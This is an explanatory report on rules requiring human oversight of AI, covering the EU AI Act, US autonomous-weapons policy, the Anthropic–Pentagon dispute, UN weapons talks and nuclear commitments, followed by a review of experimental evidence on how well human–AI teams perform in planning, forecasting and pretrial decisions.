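Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is civil law, but it regulates equipment, much as military policy does. It applies to high-risk systems, which include software that evaluates eligibility for public benefits and many tools for policing and border control. Makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

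Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require the person overseeing an AI system to review each case. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

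An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a policy directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". At the UN, American officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. A commander may exercise the judgement beforehand,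 when deciding where to send the weapon and for how long, so an operator need not approve each shot.

The Pentagon's directive does not require people to select all targets, although Defense One states that Pentagon policy does. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve one. A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

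By this definition, a machine would count as autonomous if its commander ordered it to destroy any air-defence radar that switches on in a stretch of desert within two hours. It would also count as autonomous if she ordered it to attack any military vehicle in a province for a month. In both cases, the commander specifies the type of target and the machine finds the individual targets.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon goes through a second review before troops receive it, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that realistic tests have covered enemy countermeasures, that operators can understand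 the controls, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

They also check that the weapon finishes its attacks within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stops or requests instructions. A weapon that strayed out of the desert would fail this check. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon that attacked across a province for a month would pass if the commander intended it. An official who thought the order reckless would have to object on another ground, such as the risk to bystanders.

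Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- defences for bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- supervised defences, again only against equipment, for uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers

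A ship's automatic defence against missiles fits the second exemption. A gun that fired automatically at people approaching a base would not, because its targets would be people rather than equipment. But the directive doesn't ban such a gun, and the senior officials could approve it. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the requirement that the design allow appropriate human judgement.

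The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber capabilities or anything that isn't a weapon system. Maven probably belongs to the last group when it only ranks targets for staff to consider. The directive may therefore require more review of a drone that picks one vehicle than of the software that helped pick thousands of buildings.

### The update that was due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, though it may have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version.

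NSPM-11 suggests some of what an update would contain. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition. The memorandum promises rigorous oversight and keeps commanders accountable, but it doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement.

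Senator Ruben Gallego sent the Pentagon questions about the directive the same month. He asked how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that enemies would manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). Another concern is that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions.

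In April 2026, the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public, so the available evidence is a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement called human on the loop. A new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

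The same document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas", calls for ethical guidelines that it doesn't supply, and cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official described present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate, but neither is a rule that would prevent the change from one to the other.

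### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier has also tried to reserve decisions to people by contract. Anthropic provides its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. According to the Bloomberg report, the company's position is that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

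The Pentagon argues that armed forces answer to elected leaders, and that a company that can restrict a tool during a war has a veto that no voter gave it. NSPM-11 made this view policy for all suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

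Anthropic's argument is partly about how often its models fail, which the maker may know better than the buyer. Someone can accept the government's authority to decide and still think it would decide wrongly. A company that declines to sell its product for one purpose also isn't claiming authority over anyone. However, the claim that humans should make the final decision is about more than reliability.

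The promise of "lawful use" is a weaker limit than it seems, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. The main restraint is the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Contractual limits are also weak, because they cover only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another that doesn't ask for them.

### Congress and the new command

Congress could replace policy with law, but the 2027 defence bill has mostly attracted attention for building up autonomous forces. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. In October, only the Senate's text contained the provision. No final version appears to have been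 public by early December, so it is unclear whether section 917 will stay in the bill or whether the final act will include anything about human control.

The Pentagon isn't waiting for Congress to legislate before setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the headquarters working by 1 October. Under the memo, dated 30 November, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't legislate, and the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly.

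### Promises about nuclear weapons

Military rules reserve decisions to people most clearly in nuclear policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

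The 2022 American promise covers more than the wording agreed with China. It would protect a post like Petrov's, because he informed the people who could order a launch. Under the wording agreed with China, a government could replace him with software and still claim that people controlled the decision.

None of these promises is a treaty. Biden's government repeated the American promise in guidance that accompanied his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and "associated guidance", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, so that version of the promise has presumably lapsed. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it ordered a classified annex. A 2023 bill would have banned spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control,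 but Congress didn't pass it.

| Rule | Decision covered | What a person must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Individual decisions with discretion or a margin of assessment | Make the decision | Special laws, such as the one for social benefits |
| Canada's directive | Federal decisions about people, by level of impact | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Levels I and II |
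| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision | Contract, explicit consent, an authorising law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of high-risk systems | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Military, defence and national security uses |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact uses by federal agencies | Oversee, and review appeals where appropriate | Waivers; national security systems |
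| Homeland Security Directive 139-08 | Arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties, benefit denials | Rely on something besides AI output | Waiver by the chief AI officer |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Force used by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement | Some weapons skip senior review; urgent-need waiver of that review |
| US nuclear policy of 2022 | Informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use | Stay in the loop | None stated, but a president can change the policy |

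### "Meaningful human control" as the rival standard

Many campaigners and governments consider "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak and demand "meaningful human control" instead. The British group Article 36 popularised that phrase from 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses it. Its 18 November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve such control over the use of force.

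In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a more exact meaning by proposing two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, so that it holds fire when there is a reason to. Second, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

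The month-long order to destroy vehicles across a province would probably fail the first condition, because crews will surrender and the machine may have no way to respond. The two-hour order to hit radars in an empty desert might pass, since few situations like that are likely to arise. The American directive also favours limits on time and place, so the standards overlap despite their different slogans. They differ in who may set the level. The department that wants the weapon decides what is "appropriate", whereas "meaningful" is supposed to be a minimum that no department can lower. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate" until somebody specifies what it forbids.

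In a working paper for the UN talks in August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are targets that are military in themselves, such as tanks and radars. A block of flats that the enemy has taken over as a headquarters is a lawful target only because of how the enemy uses it, so a person would have to select it. The US directive contains neither limit.

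### What the UN conference decided in November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an agreement.

The group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but left open when a person has to exercise it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the question of whether control could be indirect, for instance exercised before the system selects a target. If so, the phrase would permit much of what the American directive permits.

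By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment". In the earlier phrase "human" applied to both nouns, but now it clearly applies only to judgement. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text makes clear elsewhere that people exercise the control. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase.

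The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a later preparatory meeting, the group's chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control helps armies obey the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of control.

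The review conference of 16 to 20 November was to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

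*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the last night of the conference. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but his account of the wording is specific. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", and during the night this was reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, the mandate was only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

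The experts now have two years to do this and to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and insisted that the path to binding rules is still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee's resolution.

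The mandate doesn't exclude a treaty, as Nakamitsu says, but any member that opposes one can still block it in 2028, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Governments frustrated by delay did that for landmines in the 1990s by negotiating the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it gradually reduced its stockpile of mines.

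## What controlled experiments show about team performance

Laws can require a person to take part in a decision, but that doesn't make the decision better. To find out whether people help, researchers give the same task to people alone, to software alone, and to people who can see the software's output.

### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 old disability claims for which it now knows the right answers. Caseworkers alone get 80 right, the software alone gets 88 right, and caseworkers who see the software's recommendation get 85 right. Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, which here is five claims. Synergy is the team's gain over the better of the two working alone, which here is the software, so synergy is negative three claims. The company that sells the software could truthfully advertise an improvement even though the team did worse than the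 software alone.

The right measure depends on the agency's alternatives. If the law lets software decide claims alone, the three lost claims count against keeping a caseworker. If the law requires an official, as Germany's does for discretionary decisions, the agency only needs to know whether the five extra claims are worth what the software costs. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They add that most people who praise human-AI teams are implicitly claiming synergy, because otherwise they would use whichever of the human or the AI performs better alone.

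### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They searched the literature in July 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each of the 74 appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The papers covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which produced 370 effect sizes. Each effect size measures the difference between a team's performance and its baseline.

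The experiments used very different scores, such as the share of images that people classified correctly or the error in a predicted house price. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and Hedges' *g* includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the better of the person and the machine averages 80 points working alone, with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of −0.23 means the team averages 77.7. Researchers usually call a *g* of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The statistic does not measure how much harm the errors do.

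| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

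On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. The average loss is small, and it doesn't depend on any one study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out one result, experiment or paper at a time, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found no sign that journals had favoured certain results on synergy, but they did find signs of this for augmentation. They didn't correct for it, so the true gain over people alone may be less than 0.64.

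In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when awarding or refusing a benefit. These tasks supplied about 85% of the effect sizes. In a creation task, participants produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did better at creation tasks than at decision tasks. However, the pooled result for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so it does not support the statement in MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), that teams are often better than either people or AI alone at many creative tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task is mildly encouraging for staff who use software to draft a plan or a letter of reasons, and less so for those who use it to choose between fixed options.

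The synergy results also varied widely around the average. Almost 98% of this variation reflected real differences between experiments, and the rest was due to chance. An agency's own team could therefore score far above or below the average of −0.23.

### Why it matters who is better alone

The results in the table differ most clearly by which partner was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81%, and the two together reached 90%.

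Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. We can estimate how large that difference could be if we assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that the team is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. The team's score then depends on the cases where only one is right. With the hotel reviews, these were about 48% of all cases. Participants chose the right answer in about six in ten of these, but would have done better by always trusting the AI, which was right in about seven in ten. With the birds, only one was right in about 36% of cases. Participants chose correctly in nearly nine in ten of these, whereas always trusting themselves would have worked in only six in ten. Real errors are seldom completely unrelated, so these figures are rough.

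Another, simpler reason may be that in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If the person is better than the AI, the team starts from that person's level and any good advice raises it further. If the AI is better, the person has to give up many of their own opinions just to match it, which people are often unwilling to do.

This is awkward for governments because software will outperform people at more tasks as it improves. In the experiments where AI was stronger than people, it helped them more than usual (an augmentation of 0.74), but they made its results worse. An agency's officials could therefore become more accurate every year while the argument that they improve on the software gets weaker.

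Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI's output and showing them how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average. The type of participant made no significant difference either.

Most methods of function allocation involve giving some cases or subtasks to people and the rest to machines. The experiments provide little evidence about this approach. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person chose between them. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the approach works.

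### Feedback and practice

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They went back to all 74 papers and found that a typical participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

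Average synergy was 0.12 when participants had feedback and −0.17 when they had none. The difference is uncertain. Berger and colleagues estimate it at 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Neither average is clearly different from zero.

The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, although that average comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. A likely reason is that people can accept a wrong answer because its explanation is plausible, and they can learn which explanations to distrust only if they later see the right answer. If so, an agency that buys software with good explanations but never tells its staff how their cases turned out may be making its decisions worse.

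None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so teams in the studies with feedback may have done better for another reason. Berger and colleagues checked the other features that Vaccaro's team had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They also found that participants in three studies with published results for each case learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had some useful signal of when it was right.

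A benefits agency could train caseworkers by having them decide a few hundred old claims with the software's help and showing them the settled answer after each one. Feedback on live claims is much slower and patchier, and commanders often get even less. An officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, so the gains they hope for may be smallest in the decisions that worry people most.

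### Older systems and unusual participants

Every system in the meta-analysis dates from mid-2023 or earlier, and it's unclear how newer ones would change the result. With more accurate AI, people would lower the team's performance on more tasks. But current models can discuss a case and revise a draft instead of just displaying a score. Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this cycle of drafting and editing makes generative AI better suited to collaboration than earlier systems.

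The 2025 wildfire game, in which software narrowed the players' choices, produced synergy of only about 2%. In May 2026, Turchi and colleagues still described studies that find true synergy as scarce.

The participants in the meta-analysis included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). The type of participant made no significant difference, so the use of lay people probably doesn't explain the poor results by itself. But an experiment that gives everyone the same file on a screen removes much of what an experienced caseworker could add from interviews and phone calls.

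Most of the experiments also counted every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that when a rare error is extremely harmful, a less accurate team may still be the better choice. Suppose that software makes five errors in 100 cases, one of which does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary error, while a team makes eight errors, all ordinary. An office that measured only accuracy would choose the software, even though its five errors do as much harm as 54 ordinary ones.

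### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested newer systems with professional air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In each experiment in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, software companies and a military coding team spend about two weeks building tools for these managers. The Air Force ran three of the experiments in 2025, all in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

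| Experiment | Task | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions towards a target, or someone in need of rescue or supplies, are possible, permitted and desirable | Teams with tools decided seven times faster; the software made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for an identified target | Software produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with similar accuracy |
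| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete plans that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

The Air Force ran the experiments and reported the results itself, mainly in articles by its public affairs staff. It does not appear to have published the data. The articles leave out how many battle managers took part and how much the scores varied between them.

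In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had, and generated three times as many valid solutions. But everybody used the software second, after practising on a similar scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have measured that effect by having some crews do both rounds without the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could easily account for a small change in errors.

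The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all the software's plans would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

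The two accounts are compatible if people's plans had just as many faults. The software produced each plan about 400 times faster than people did, but checking the plans reduces that advantage. If a battle manager needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the team takes just over a minute per plan, while people working alone take a little over five. The team is then about five times faster, which is still useful. Finding a subtle error could well take longer than a minute, and 300 solutions to one problem are far more than anyone could check.

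### What 97% against 48% compares

In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting, or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their own. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

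Those percentages compare software alone with people alone. Henley gives no score for people using the software, so the result is not evidence of augmentation or synergy. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% seems to cover all the human participants. Comparing the best tool with the average participant exaggerates the gap, though this probably doesn't explain all of it.

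Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of the human participants knew air operations, but one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Both the people and the AI tools received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

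Another gap is that the DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, which was involved in the example of a subtle error in DASH 2. Staff had to announce weather effects, such as a closed airfield, themselves. The software may have improved a great deal between July and September, or the new test may have been less demanding in the area where the software had been weak.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions", which gave her crew something to build on. Building on a draft plan is closer to a creation task than to choosing from a list, and the meta-analysis suggests that teams do better at creation tasks. The Air Force could test this by comparing the scores of plans that crews finished with the software's help with the scores of the software's own plans.

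Experiments continued in 2026, but few numbers have been published so far. The first of a larger series, called MASH, took place in May. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends again showed much faster decisions but analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later DASH, reports Ohlund as saying that future experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

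### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested people and machines on predictions about world events in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran for nearly three years, until May 2020. According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*, statistical methods can handle many questions but are often badly suited to unusual or newly emerging ones. The agency hoped that people would make up for this weakness.

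In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe SAGE, a system they built for the competition. Over eight months, 1,085 users forecast the answers to 398 questions about matters such as battle deaths, flu cases, exchange rates and the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019. Users gave each possible answer a probability, and SAGE combined these forecasts with those of its statistical models. It gave more weight to forecasters with a better record, adjusted for overconfidence, and took account of how soon the answer was due.

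The researchers also randomly assigned 547 participants to three versions of the website. The first showed historical data on the question. The second added a forecast from a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past data. The third also let users adjust the model. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions.

The complete system was more accurate than a baseline of people without machine forecasts. IARPA puts the competition's gain over the human-only baseline at 10%. Skilled forecasters who saw the model's predictions also did better than those who saw only historical data. The people who built SAGE and the agency that funded it reported these results, but the random assignment makes the comparison stronger than those in DASH. The journal *AI Magazine* also published the study, with a detailed description of the method. It isn't clear whether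 the individual forecasts are public.

These gains are augmentation because the comparison is with people alone. Synergy would be hard to define across all the questions because the standard model had no forecast for more than half of them. Vaccaro and colleagues left out experiments like this, in which one partner can't do the whole task alone, so they may have missed some of the situations where people and machines depend on each other most.

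SAGE avoided one problem that hurts other teams. Although users could decide how far to trust the model, the final forecast came from a formula. Suppose that a person's estimate of the Nairobi price is typically wrong by 10 shillings and the model's by 8, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. The average of the two estimates is then typically wrong by

√(10² + 8²) / 2 ≈ 6.4 shillings,

which is better than either. The errors partly cancel, and nobody has to work out who is right. If the person and the model always erred together, the average would be off by 9, which is worse than the model alone. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically.

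An agency could use this method for estimates, such as how likely a claimant is to recover within a year. It is harder to use for the decision itself, because nobody can average an award and a refusal. Some laws also require an official to make the decision, and an official whose opinion is just one input to a formula hasn't done that.

SAGE's models also date from around 2019. They were simple statistical methods, which the researchers found tended to beat more complicated ones because new kinds of questions kept arriving with only a few hours' notice. Current language models can read the news, so the share of questions that only people can attempt is surely smaller now, though the competition can't show by how much.

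### Whether people should take the complex decisions

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did best when the person was the stronger partner. The usual argument for giving complex decisions to people assumes that they handle complexity better than software does, and the finding supports that argument where the assumption is true. But the meta-analysis didn't sort tasks by complexity, so it doesn't show that people are better at complex ones.

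In DASH 3, software did far better than trained people on complex, unfamiliar problems, even allowing for the caveats, so such problems don't necessarily favour people. The problems had many parts, but the briefing contained the relevant facts about missiles, jammers and the commander's aims, and software is good at combining large numbers of recorded facts. Many of the forecasting questions were hard for a different reason. A question about whether two governments will sign an agreement next month may have few parts, but no table of past figures contains the answer. The model could not forecast these, but a person who knew the region could at least make an informed guess.

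Missing information that a person can supply is a better reason to give them a decision than complexity, which is a poor reason by itself. A tax return with 400 entries may be best left to software, while a two-page claim that contradicts what the claimant said at interview may need an official.

None of these experiments tests decisions about values. Researchers can score an answer only if they know the right one, or at least agree on what counts as good, so their tasks mostly measure prediction. Even in DASH 3, a viable plan was one that would work, and such a plan could still kill more civilians than a commander should accept. If the Air Force does set problems with no perfect answer, it will have to judge whose opinion of a good answer counts.

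An agency can test how well its own staff and software make predictions, rather than rely on averages from other people's experiments. Vaccaro recommends randomised tests that compare people, software and the two together. If caseworkers alone get 80% of claims right, an agency would need them to decide about 900 claims alone and another 900 with the software to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 85%. A large benefits office handles that many claims in a few weeks, and it could run the software by itself on all 1,800 at little cost. It should measure accuracy separately for each type of claim, since caseworkers may be more accurate than the software on one type and less accurate on another.

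## How teams have performed in courts, welfare and policing

Several courts and child-protection agencies have tested teams of officials and software on live cases. Most of the tools are simple scores fitted to old records well before 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judges and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

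### A risk score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether a newly arrested person can be released just by signing a promise to return for trial (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). People who can't pay cash bail stay in jail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The county took part from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout. It rated the defendant's risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, flagged a risk of violent crime, and recommended a signature bond or cash bail. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer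 sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation 30.1% of the time without the printout and 24.5% of the time with it, so having the printout increased agreement by only about six cases in every 100. Some decisions shifted towards cash bail and others away from it, and the share of people who got cash bail stayed at about 25%.

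### Nobody sees what a detained person would have done

To find out whether the score made the judge more accurate, researchers have to count mistakes. They can count the people who committed a crime after a lenient decision, but not those jailed needlessly, because nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and jails 200. If 160 of those released commit a crime, the court knows it wrongly released 160 people. But it can't observe how many of the 200 in jail would have behaved well if released, so the number of needless detentions could be anything from 0 to 200. A benefits agency has a similar problem if it never learns which of the people it refused were entitled to the money.

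A randomised trial solves part of this. Take two random groups of 1,000 defendants, and let *T* be the number in each who would offend if they got a signature bond. Nobody knows *T*, but it should be about the same in both. Suppose the judge sets cash bail for 250 people in each group, and these numbers of people offend after getting a signature bond:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
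| Offended after a signature bond (missed) | 180 | 170 |
| Would have offended, but got cash bail | *T* − 180 | *T* − 170 |
| Got cash bail needlessly | 250 − (*T* − 180) | 250 − (*T* − 170) |
| Total mistakes (missed plus needless) | 610 − *T* | 590 − *T* |

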